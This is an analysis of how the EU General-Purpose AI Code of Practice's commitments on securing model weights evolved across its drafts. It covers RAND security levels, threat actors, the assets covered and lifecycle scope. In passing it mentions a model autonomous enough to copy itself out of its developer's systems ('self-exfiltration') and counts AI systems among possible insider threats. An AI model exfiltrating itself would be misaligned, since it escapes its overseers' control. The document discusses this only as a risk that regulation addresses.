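# How the security commitments for AI model weights changed across the drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

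## The law, the drafting process and the RAND security levels

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary text that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. A company that signs it becomes a Signatory. The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters address every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The safety and security chapter addresses a much smaller group, the providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. It contains the rules on protecting model weights from theft, and the drafters published three earlier versions of those rules.

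Model weights (called "parameters" in the final Code) are the numbers that a model learns in training. Producing them takes a vast amount of computing. The Act's training threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. Copying the weights takes very little computing, and anyone who obtains the files and has enough hardware can run the model.

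For the provider this is a commercial loss, but the AI Act regulates it for a different reason. Systemic risk, in the Act's definition, is a risk specific to the most capable models. It affects the EU market significantly, through the reach of the models or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale. Providers hold such risks down largely by controlling how people use a model. A company that sells access over the internet can filter requests, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether, and none of this touches a stolen copy. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests helps only a little more, because a thief who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. So a good deal of the safety chapter works only while the provider still controls the weights. (Some providers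 publish their weights on purpose, and for them theft of those weights is not a meaningful worry.)

### The legal duty and what a signature proves

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Under point (d), as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, they must also "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Article does not define "adequate" or use the word "weights".

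The Act mentions model weights in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose without creating duties of their own. Under Recital 114 in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the protection is due whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside another product. Recital 115 of the same edition lists what providers should consider: accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It suggests providers could secure "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" through operational security, specific cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions, and both cyber and physical access controls, all "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

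It is less clear when the duty begins. Recital 115 extends protection along the entire lifecycle of the model, but only "if appropriate". The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider could therefore argue that it has no obligations under Article 55 until release. The Code's drafters took the wider view from the first draft, which covered weights that nobody outside the company had yet used.

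Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examined these provisions, to which legal scholars had until then paid little attention. They found legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 55 and Article 15, which sets the robustness and cybersecurity rules for high-risk AI systems.

The usual EU remedy for a vague requirement is a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write detailed rules at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must start by assuming that it complies. According to CSIS, legislators could not take that route here because the obligations for general-purpose models applied twelve months after the Act entered into force, standard-setting takes much longer, and few people outside a handful of companies knew how to manage such models. They chose a code of practice as a stopgap. Article 55(2) lets providers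 rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Signing the Code therefore gives a provider some legal benefit, though less than conformity with a harmonised standard. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission promised Signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways. CSIS expected formal approval to have effects close to a presumption of conformity, a term the law reserves for harmonised standards. But according to the preambles of the first and third drafts, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and Mondaq's summary of the final Code, *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, includes the same reservation. A Signatory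 that does everything in the security commitment thus has a good argument that it protects its model weights adequately, but the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models) can still disagree.

### Who drafted the Code, and when

The AI Office organised the drafting but left the writing to thirteen independent experts, whom it appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and also considered gender and geographic diversity. CSIS reports that the AI Office first leaned towards a closed process but opened it after public and political pressure.

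Working Group 3 covered technical mitigation, including the security of model weights. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of deep learning, and its vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, Working Group 2 covered the assessment of systemic risk, and Working Group 4 covered governance inside the companies.

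An opening consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people joined the online meeting that started the drafting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). According to CSIS, more than two-thirds of the participants were individual experts and academics, 21 percent were from industry and 4 percent were model providers. The providers' small share does not reflect their influence, because they also met the chairs in separate workshops.

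Each round then ran in much the same way. The chairs published a draft, discussed it with the working groups and the providers, collected written comments and wrote the next version. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024, two weeks after publication, and the second draft followed three weeks later, on 19 December. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Those figures cover the entire Code, including copyright, so they don't show how many respondents commented on weights.

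The European Commission expected to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025 (*Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024), but it came out on 11 March. On that date the Commission still expected a final Code in May (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The legal deadline of 2 May 2025 (1 May in the first draft) passed without a Code.

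Reports at the time gave several reasons for the delay. Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, attributed it to efforts to align the Code with separate guidelines on the same rules and to win the support of major AI companies while the US government was applying pressure. Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, mentioned criticism from publishers, large technology companies and the US Mission to the EU. None of these reasons is specific to the security rules.

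On 12 May 2025 Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said that providers would see the final text in July. In early July a Commission spokesperson said that the European AI Board, where the member states sit, was considering the end of 2025 as the time to implement the Code, which Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of businesses face wait for EU AI compliance guide* (2025) described as a six-month delay. The final Code was published within a week, on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI obligations* (2025) notes that the Commission confirmed its formal approval on 1 August, after it and the AI Board had assessed whether the Code was adequate.

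| Text | Date | Where the security commitment is | Comments on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Sub-Measure 12.2, under Measure 12 | 354 submissions; deadline 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Commitment 12 | 336 submissions; deadline 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Commitment II.7 | Deadline 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Commitment 6, with Appendix 4 | None (final text) |

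The label on the second column of numbers changes because the drafters renamed the Code's levels after the first draft. That draft had Measures at the top, Sub-Measures below them, and then key performance indicators (KPIs), numerical targets that the drafters mostly had yet to write. From the second draft on, a Commitment is the general promise and a Measure is a specific step under it. The second draft included preliminary examples of KPIs, but the chairs removed them in the third draft and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version.

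The AI Office could not enforce any of this for the first year. Its powers over new models, which include requests for information, access to models and recalls, began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### RAND's five security levels

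An "adequate" level of protection is hard to test because the word doesn't specify whom the protection is supposed to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, sorts possible attackers by capability. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest kind of attacker that a provider's system could probably thwart.

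| Level | Strongest attacker the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, in operations to which they give top priority |

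The levels build on each other, so a system at SL3 should also withstand everything in the two rows above it. A system meets a level if it can probably withstand a particular class of attacker, so a provider could fully meet SL3 and still lose its weights to a state. The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends partly on how much a state wants a particular model. A provider cannot observe this directly, and it may change as the provider's models become more capable.

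A regulator can use a level such as SL3 to specify which attackers a provider must keep out, while leaving the choice of methods to the provider. An outside tester can then try to break in with the resources of those attackers. The third draft set SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum, but the final Code dropped the level. The drafters described SL3 attackers as "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", and they counted AI systems as well as people as possible insiders.

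### The starting text: Measure 12 of the first draft

The security provisions of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contain nothing of this kind. The draft describes itself as light in detail, partly for lack of time, and covers safety and security together in one provision, Measure 12, titled "Mitigations".

Measure 12 relied on the Safety and Security Framework, a document in which each provider would set out how it will manage systemic risk. Signatories committed to include a mapping from each systemic risk indicator or tier of severity to the safety and security mitigations that were "proportionally necessary" for it. The drafters had described this in their introduction as an "if-then" requirement: if a model turns out to have capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place. In a hypothetical case, a provider might assign models that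 give real help to someone building a biological weapon to its second-highest tier, and specify how it will guard the weights of any such model.

At a minimum, providers had to design the mapping to keep systemic risks "below an intolerable level". They also had to describe how they would reduce risk further, and to build on AI Office guidance "where available". But this minimum depended on where the tiers were set, and CSIS pointed out that their definition was among the draft's open questions. Two companies with equally dangerous models could have drawn up quite different mappings, each defensible under Measure 12.

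Four Sub-Measures set out the details. Sub-Measure 12.1 covered safety mitigations for risks from a model's use, including changes to the model's behaviour, safeguards around it in a deployed system, and countermeasures or safety tools for other actors. Sub-Measure 12.3 required providers to set out the limitations of their existing mitigations and to state where no appropriate mitigation yet existed for a given tier. A provider might therefore have had to state that it could not protect its most dangerous model against the attackers most likely to want it. Sub-Measure 12.4 required a process for checking that the mapping stayed adequate as circumstances changed. It gave as examples advances in capability elicitation (the techniques that bring out what a model can do) and changes in the cybersecurity landscape.

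Sub-Measure 12.2 was the security provision proper. It concerned the risk that comes from possession, where 12.1 concerned use. Signatories would detail in their Framework the security mitigations they would implement to reduce systemic risk from the possession of

- the unreleased weights of a systemic-risk model, and
- "related unreleased assets and information necessary to train or use such unreleased models".

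The timing of the mitigations depended on how the provider released the model. For an unreleased model, they should apply during development, before the provider had assessed the risks well enough to justify deploying it. If customers could use the model without receiving its weights, the mitigations should also apply during and after deployment. They need not apply to models with openly released weights or related assets.

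The protection had to be proportional to the risk indicators or tiers of severity. As to its content, the drafters wrote that the mitigations "could entail" four things:

- protection of weights and assets at rest, in motion and in use (that is, in storage, during transfer and while the model is running), including in the hardware where appropriate;
- access control, monitoring, and hardened interfaces to the weights and assets;
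- assurance through ongoing security red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and through accredited security reviews;
- screening for insider threats.

This is a sensible list, and it covers more than the examples in Recital 115. But "could entail" makes each item an illustration, so a provider would not have broken Sub-Measure 12.2 merely by leaving out hardware protection or accredited reviews. Its firm obligation was to document the mitigations it had chosen, in proportion to tiers that it applied itself. Insiders are the only attackers the provision mentions, and only as a risk to screen for.

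The drafters knew they had not specified how strong the protection should be. Directly below Sub-Measure 12.2, they asked commenters which cybersecurity and information security standards should apply to systemic-risk models, depending on the risk indicators and tiers of severity, and how those standards should differ from existing cybersecurity standards in other domains.

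## Which attackers the security had to withstand

Sub-Measure 12.2 of the first draft ended with the question of which security standards should apply. Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed an answer. It split Measure 12 into two Commitments, one on safety and one on security. Under the security Commitment, Signatories would design their security to stop theft by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats", in line with RAND's security level SL3.

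The first draft had each company grade the danger of its own model and choose protection to match. The second draft required the same minimum for every unreleased systemic-risk model, whatever grade the company gave it. That minimum was also specific enough that someone who doubted the company's security could ask whether it would probably stop a well-funded criminal group, or an angry employee with a login, from getting the weights.

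### SL3 as a proposal

The drafters explained the change in a short note under the Commitment. Commenters on the first draft had asked for more concrete mitigations, so the drafters specified a level "that we believe to be appropriate for Signatories" and said they anticipated feedback on it. The note gives no reason for choosing SL3 over SL2 or SL4. In their opening statement, the chairs also warned readers not to treat anything in the text as settled, because they had had little time since the first draft and expected significant updates before the third.

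The wording on state attackers was much softer. If Signatories expected state-level adversaries to try to steal the weights, the drafters only encouraged them to research and implement protection in line with SL4 or above. A company could have known that a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal its model, stayed at SL3, and still kept its commitment.

By contrast, the second draft gave Signatories little choice of methods. Five Measures listed controls that a Signatory's security "will include", from password policies to data centre inspections, so a company had to be in line with SL3 and also carry out every item on the lists. In the preceding Commitment, on safety mitigations, the same drafters had argued against fixed lists because they might go out of date or even become counterproductive, and had written that an approach based on outcomes was probably the most effective.

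### A floor and a trigger in the third draft

In the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, the drafters applied that reasoning to security too. Their summary of changes mentions feedback about how prescriptive the security measures were. In response, they adopted "an outcome-based approach" that focused on SL3 and left the choice of tools to the company. The lists of controls became "illustrative examples", and SL3 became binding. Five Measures, on general good practice, testing, stored weights, interfaces and insiders, each required protection "so as to meet at least the RAND SL3 security goal".

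The headline Commitment specified SL3 "or equivalent", which would have let a company use a different scale, but the five Measures left out "or equivalent". A company using another scale would have had to argue that the Commitment took priority over the Measures. The chairs admitted that the draft was not yet as clear as they expected the final version to be, and this inconsistency looks like one of the places they had in mind.

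The headline also committed Signatories to "achieve higher security goals (e.g. RAND SL4 or SL5)", as specified in the Measures. Only Measure II.7.8 specifies such a goal. Under it, Signatories "shall advance research on and implement" protection in line with at least SL4 or equivalent if they reasonably foresee threats from OC4-level adversaries. RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC), and each security level corresponds to the attacker of the same number, so SL4 should stop an OC4 attacker, such as a state intelligence agency.

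This was much stricter than the second draft. The drafters replaced encouragement with an obligation and changed the condition that triggers it, from a company expecting attempts at theft to a company reasonably foreseeing a threat. A company that had never looked into who might want its model could honestly say it expected no attempts at theft, but it would have more trouble showing that no threat was reasonably foreseeable.

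The headline mentions SL5 as an example of a higher goal, but no Measure sets out when a Signatory would have to reach it. A Signatory that foresaw a top-priority operation by the most capable state in the world would still have met Measure II.7.8 by reaching SL4.

Reporting requirements were a second route to stronger protection. Under Measure II.9.2, companies had to tell the AI Office about significant systemic risks that could arise while a model was still in development. Examples included security that was inappropriate for the risk the company forecast from the model, and a model with enough autonomy to copy itself out of the company's systems. Where such a risk existed and the situation had changed materially, the company had to update its assessment at development milestones. For the risk of a leak, the update would focus on the company's efforts to add security. So a company at SL3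 with an unusually dangerous model in training would have had to explain its security even if it foresaw no state attackers, but the measure would not have required it to reach any particular security level.

The drafters loosened the security commitments for all Signatories in one way. Measure II.7.6 let Signatories secure their riskiest models first, for example by protecting later checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) before earlier ones. The drafters cited feedback about proportionality.

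### What SL3 demands, and what lies beyond it

The third draft's examples suggest how much work the drafters thought SL3 would require. A company would keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, run background checks on people who could access them, and have testers frequently try to break in.

Besides SL3, the drafters required companies to follow ordinary corporate security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The two requirements differ because certification to a standard like ISO/IEC 27001 mostly shows that a company runs its security in an orderly way, not that any particular attacker would fail.

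SL3 seems to be within reach of a large AI company, though expensive. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template to help companies draft the safety framework that the Code requires. The imaginary company in the template promises SL3 protection before it develops a model that reaches certain risk tiers, among them autonomous cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. METR describes SL3 as enough to prevent theft "by most malicious attackers". It warns that the mitigations in the template may not be sufficient for their tiers, but it probably wouldn't offer companies a sample promise that none of them could keep.

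In METR's August 2025 template, an imaginary company lists among its limitations that "RAND SL4+ security measures have not yet been developed", although the RAND report outlines them. METR makes this claim in a single sentence and does not break it down by measure. If it is right, a company can reach SL3 with money and discipline, but SL4 also depends on engineering that nobody had finished at the time.

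This makes the drafters' choices easier to understand. In the second draft they may have only encouraged SL4 because they could not fairly demand it. In the third they demanded it, but paired "implement" with "advance research on", which seems to acknowledge that the tools did not exist yet. They did not settle what should happen if a company foresees OC4-level attackers today but cannot buy or build SL4 protection for another two years. Measure II.7.8 contains no grace period, and it does not require the company to stop training in the meantime. Such a company would have had a strong motive to conclude that state attackers were not reasonably foreseeable after all.

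### The Security Goal

The final Code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), sets no required security level. In Commitment 6, Signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", the phrase from Article 55 of the Act, so that the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. Under Measure 6.1, each Signatory defines its own Security Goal, which specifies the threat actors its security is meant to protect against. The goal must include non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors", and the Signatory must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

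Once a company has set its Security Goal, Measure 6.2 requires it to implement appropriate mitigations to meet the goal, and Appendix 4.5 requires it to obtain assurance that they do. The only remaining mention of RAND is in Measure 7.3, which requires the company to describe in its Model Report to the AI Office how its mitigations meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". A company whose security falls well short of SL3 can satisfy that reporting duty by describing the shortfall accurately.

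The drafters attached notes explaining their reasons to the second and third drafts, but the final Code has none. The chairs and vice-chairs issued a statement, which appears with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) on a website that reproduces the Code. They mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without saying which parts of the text these affected, and they did not refer to SL3, RAND or the Security Goal.

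The reasons for the change can therefore only be inferred, but one plausible factor is the number of companies. In the same statement, the chairs say they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models may pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. A flat SL3 minimum is easier to justify for a few of the richest AI developers than for the developers of all those models. A goal that depends on a model's capabilities will suit a wider range of companies.

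The legal constraints may also have played a part. The Act requires "adequate" protection, and a fixed level from RAND, an American research organisation, is an awkward way to define a word in an EU regulation. The drafting principles in the earlier drafts also referred to relying on standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting bodies, and RAND is neither. This is a guess, and the chairs may have meant something else. Companies and other groups had also pressed for changes to the level, some wanting it higher and others lower.

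### Whether the final text is weaker

| Text | Attackers the company must plan for | Minimum strength | If the company expects state attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | None specified; insider screening is an example | None; in proportion to the company's own risk tiers | No separate rule |
| Second draft | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors; insiders | In line with SL3 | Encouragement to work towards SL4 or above |
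| Third draft | Well-resourced, motivated non-state adversaries; insiders, including AI systems | At least SL3 or equivalent | Must implement at least SL4 or equivalent if it reasonably foresees OC4-level attackers |
| Final Code | Non-state external threats; insiders; other expected actors | Set by the company's own Security Goal | Must include them in its Security Goal and meet it |

A company that wanted to do as little as possible might state that its security is meant to protect against "outside hackers and criminals, and our own staff", and that it expects no other attackers. Under the first draft, the company would not have needed to make this statement. Under the second and third drafts, the statement would have made no difference, because the drafters had already chosen the attackers and the company had to reach SL3 regardless. Under the final Code, the statement determines how much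 security the company must provide, so its meaning matters a great deal.

The phrase "non-state external threats" in Measure 6.1 can be read in two ways. On a broad reading, it covers every non-state attacker outside the company, including the best-funded crime syndicates. The minimum would then be close to SL3 in substance, and the drafters would have removed little more than the label. On a narrow reading, the company specifies which non-state attackers it has in mind, and it may choose modest ones. It could plan for opportunistic professional hackers, which is about SL2, and still have included non-state external threats. Keeping the words "well-resourced" and "motivated", which the drafters dropped, would have settled the question in favour of the broad reading.

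The final Code contains support for the broad reading. According to its recitals, companies must interpret every Measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. Companies must also consider what their models can do. A security goal that extends only to opportunistic hackers looks hard to defend for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, since a crime syndicate or terrorist group would obviously want such a model.

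The AI Office would need more steps to show that a company's security is inadequate than it would have under the third draft. Under that draft, it would have compared the company's protection with SL3. Now it has to show that the company's Security Goal is too low, which depends on whether the risk from theft is "acceptable". The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk under Measure 4.1, though it must justify them and leave a safety margin that allows for attackers getting around its security. Because a modest goal will satisfy lenient criteria, the AI Office would need to challenge the justification for the criteria before it could challenge the security.

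The third draft would have been somewhat easier to enforce, because the AI Office and the company would have been judging security against the same attacker. They could still have disagreed about the result. SL3 depends on whether a system could probably stop a class of attackers, and two competent testers could reach different conclusions about that. The phrase "or equivalent" would also have led to disputes.

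For companies that do expect state attackers, the final Code is stronger than the second draft, which did not require them to act on that expectation. The final Code requires them to include "other expected threat actors" in their Security Goal and then meet that goal. In one respect it is also stronger than the third draft, because it has no cap, whereas the third draft's obligation stopped at SL4 even for a company that expected the most capable state operations.

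The weak point is the word "expected", which is not qualified by "reasonably". Measure 6.1 does not mention states, so a company can leave them out by saying that it does not expect them to attack. This would be a surprising claim from a frontier developer, and METR's template includes the theft of a model "by a top state cyberattacker" among its example risk scenarios. But a company that says it expects such an attacker commits itself to stopping one, which it may be unable to do if METR is right about SL4. Companies had the same motive to leave states out under the third draft, but the final Code makes it easier to do so.

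The final Code is stricter than the third draft on security controls. The lists, which the drafters had turned into examples, became requirements again in Appendix 4, though a company may use an alternative that achieves the same objective. Even the hypothetical company with its modest goal would have to encrypt its stored weights and check the backgrounds of staff who can reach them, or use equally effective alternatives. (Commitment 6 exempts models that are less capable than one already available for download.) These requirements limit how bad its security could be, but meeting them would not show that it could stop a determined criminal group, because a company can install every listed control and configure them badly.

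METR's template shows what the change meant for a company writing its own policy. In the summary of an earlier version, based on the third draft, the imaginary company promised security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", with higher requirements for riskier models. In the August 2025 version, based on the final Code, the same passage requires robust mitigations that protect against threat actors. SL3 now appears further down, in the example risk tiers, next to a note that the Code does not prescribe these tiers. A company can still commit to SL3, for instance in the high-level description of the security each risk tier would require, which its framework must include under Measure 1.1.

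On balance, the final text is weaker for companies looking to do the minimum, which is where the drafters most needed it to be strong. For a company that takes its own threat assessment seriously, the change may make little difference, and the final text could even require more. The AI Office could narrow the gap without reopening the Code. The chairs recommended in their statement that it publish guidance on how to comply as the technology develops, and it could use that guidance to specify which attackers it thinks any frontier developer should expect.

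### What companies had already promised

The change would matter less if the main developers had already committed to SL3 or something similar. Most had made some promise about protecting weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published safety policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and lists model weight security as a common element.

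*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer comparison. It was published on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code, but it covers the third draft. For each Measure, the researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for matching passages. They found relevant quotes from at least five companies for most of the Measures in Commitments II.1 to II.16. This suggests that much of the third draft described practices that several companies already said they followed, which weakens the complaint that the drafters were inventing new burdens.

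We learn less about SL3 from this result, because it covers the whole safety and security section, and security was only one of sixteen Commitments. A relevant quote is also weak evidence. A company that writes "we limit access to our weights" has said something relevant to the Measure on access, but has not promised to stop a crime syndicate. Stelling and colleagues say that their report does not indicate legal compliance. They looked at what companies had written, so even a perfect match would not show that a company had done what it wrote.

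Signatories report their Security Goal to the AI Office in the Model Report, and the Code requires public summaries only where they are necessary, so the companies' own frameworks are usually the closest substitute that outsiders can read. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared five of these frameworks with Measures 6.1 and 6.2. It shows that companies were handling the Security Goal differently in the autumn of 2025.

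Anthropic's approach was the closest to a Security Goal. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy included a security standard called ASL-3 (a level on Anthropic's own scale, distinct from SL3). According to the Future of Life Institute, the standard clearly defined which threat actors were in and out of scope. But the Institute criticized the measures as high-level outcomes without actionable or measurable protocols.

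Before the final Code existed, Anthropic had already decided which attackers its ASL-3 standard covered. When it announced that it would sign the Code, it used that decision to argue for flexible rules. It wrote that its latest update had clarified the standard's scope, based on a better understanding of the threats and of what its models could do. Measure 6.1 asks companies to go through much the same process, in which they can decide that some attackers are out of scope. Under the third draft, Anthropic could not have gone below SL3 by excluding attackers.

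Google DeepMind took nearly the opposite approach. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, published two months after the final Code, still used RAND's scale and set security controls at levels generally aligned with SL2, SL3 and SL4. It did not specify the measures for reaching each level, because the company expected them to "evolve substantially". This is very similar to the third draft, which fixed the level and left the methods open. An outsider can work out from RAND's definitions which attackers each level is supposed to stop.

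OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was harder to classify. The Institute found that it offered only illustrative examples of safeguards, including security controls, along with ways to assess how well they worked. Readers could not tell from these examples which controls OpenAI had committed to.

The Institute's examples for Meta and xAI are nearly all safeguards against misuse by a model's users, such as filters and staged release, and none concerns theft of the weights. Both companies are on METR's list, so their policies may well cover weight security in passages that the Institute did not summarise. Meta had declined to sign the Code. The Institute found no published framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

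Two of the five frameworks, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were older than the final Code, so neither company could have written its framework to satisfy Measure 6.1. They do show where the companies started. Anthropic had a list of attackers and Google DeepMind had a set of levels, so the AI Office would have had to translate one into the other to compare how well the two companies protected their weights.

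## Which assets and models were covered, and for how long

The list of protected assets grew up to the third draft, then shrank in the final Code to little more than the model weights. The final Code also added an exemption that could end the security commitment for even a leading model a few months after launch.

### Algorithms, training data and training code

All four texts protect weights only while they are "unreleased", meaning the company has not published them for download. Selling access to a model over the internet does not end the protection, because its weights remain unreleased.

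The first draft also covered unreleased information needed to train or use a model. The second draft, which the European Commission published a month later, replaced this with "associated assets" and gave unreleased algorithmic insights as the only example. An algorithmic insight is something a company has learned about training models well, such as a method that reaches the same performance with half the computation. The third draft defined associated assets as "any information critical to the training of the model" and added training data and training code as examples.

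Measure II.7.3 of the third draft required companies to protect associated assets to SL3, the same level as the weights, which was a demanding change. Few employees ever need to copy the weights, so a company can lock them away. But researchers read and edit training code every day, and a departing employee may remember a valuable insight that fits in a single sentence. The draft gave little help with this, since most of its examples, such as the device registry and the encryption rules, concern weights alone. Only the examples on dedicated storage devices and background checks mention associated assets.

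In the European Commission's text of the final Code's safety and security chapter, the commitment no longer covers associated assets. Commitment 6 covers "their models and their physical infrastructure", which follows the wording of Article 55 of the Act. The detailed protections in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 concern parameters only, and the background checks in Appendix 4.4 apply to people who could reach the parameters or the systems that control access to them. Appendix 4 mentions training data once, where it requires companies to check the data for signs of tampering. This check protects the model from poisoned data but does not stop anyone from copying the data.

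The term "associated assets" remains only in the glossary definition of "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which includes taking a model's associated assets. The glossary no longer explains what those are, and the term looks like a leftover from the third draft.

The final Code gives training code some protection. The general controls in Appendix 4.1, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates, cover the company's whole network, including the machines where researchers keep their code. The Act may also require more than the Code does. Recital 115, which Commitment 6 cites, includes algorithms and data sets among the things providers could secure, so the AI Office could argue that "adequate" protection extends to them. A Signatory would probably reply that the Commission approved a Code that lists only parameters.

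### What a thief could do with them

The value of the omitted assets depends on how much computing power the thief has. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but someone who steals the training code, the data and the insights behind them must still pay to train a model. A criminal group probably couldn't afford to do that at the scale of a systemic-risk model.

A state or a rival AI company could afford to train its own model from a stolen recipe, and the recipe may be worth more to them than the weights. They could use it for later models and combine it with their own methods, whereas stolen weights give them a single model that becomes outdated. They could also leave out safety work such as filtering the training data, which is the first example of a safety mitigation in Measure 5.1 of the final Code.

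Leaked insights matter even without the code or the data. If a leaked method halves the cost of training a dangerous model, more groups can afford to train one. The third draft evidently treated methods as a factor in the level of risk, because Measure II.8.5 required companies to tell the AI Office about algorithmic improvements relevant to it.

The final Code requires every company to plan for attacks by non-state groups and insiders. Its omission of training methods makes some sense for outside criminals, who have the least use for them. The omission is harder to justify for insiders, because the glossary's examples of insider threats include people who infiltrate a company for industrial espionage. A rival that already has the computing power would presumably send them for the training methods as much as for the weights. The third draft would have required companies to protect the methods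 against such people.

### Which copies of the weights count

A single model can have many sets of weights, because training produces a series of checkpoints and companies keep several variants of the finished model, some of which they never sell. One of these is often a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testers use it to find out the most harmful things the model can do. It is also the most useful version for a criminal to steal, because the thief does not have to remove any refusals.

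Measure 12.6 of the second draft covered "all versions and copies" of unreleased weights, with a numerical target of 100 percent. The final Code reaches a similar result through its definition of "model". For assessing and mitigating systemic risk, the word generally refers to all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards.

Measure 3.5 of the final Code normally requires companies to give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, for example through an interface or on hardware that the company supplies. The second and third drafts required stronger security when the methods used in testing made a model more dangerous. The final Code has a narrower requirement in Appendix 3.4, which calls for appropriate security when evaluation teams get deeper access to a model.

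### From before training to deletion

| Text | When protection begins | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | During development | No protection for openly released weights; no other end point |
| Second draft | Before training | Secure deletion or open release |
| Third draft | Before training | Secure deletion or a decision to release |
| Final Code | "Along the entire model lifecycle" | Public download or secure deletion |

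There are two reasons to start protection before training, when no weights exist yet. First, the second and third drafts also covered associated assets, and a company has its training code and many of its insights before it trains anything. Second, according to a note to the third draft, some mitigations, particularly security ones, may take up to a year to implement. A company that waited for the first checkpoint before ordering new hardware would finish the training run long before the protection was ready.

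In Commitment 6, the final Code does not mention a starting point before training. Under its first recital, the lifecycle includes development before a model reaches the market, so a company cannot wait until launch to start protecting it. Because associated assets are not covered, there is less to protect at the planning stage, but a company needs the same lead time to put security in place.

Measure 6.5 of the second draft covered models that a company had stopped selling. The company could stop assessing and mitigating such a model's risks, but it had to keep up the security if the model still counted as a systemic-risk model under the Act. The distinction is sensible because nobody can misuse a withdrawn model through the company's own service, but its weights are still just as useful to a thief.

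The third draft moved this rule into Measure II.7.6 and introduced a small error. It required protection only until secure deletion "or a decision to release" the weights or the associated assets. A company that decided in March to publish a model in June could have dropped its security for the three months in between, even if it later decided not to publish after further testing. The final Code corrects this by requiring protection until the parameters are available for download or the company has securely deleted them.

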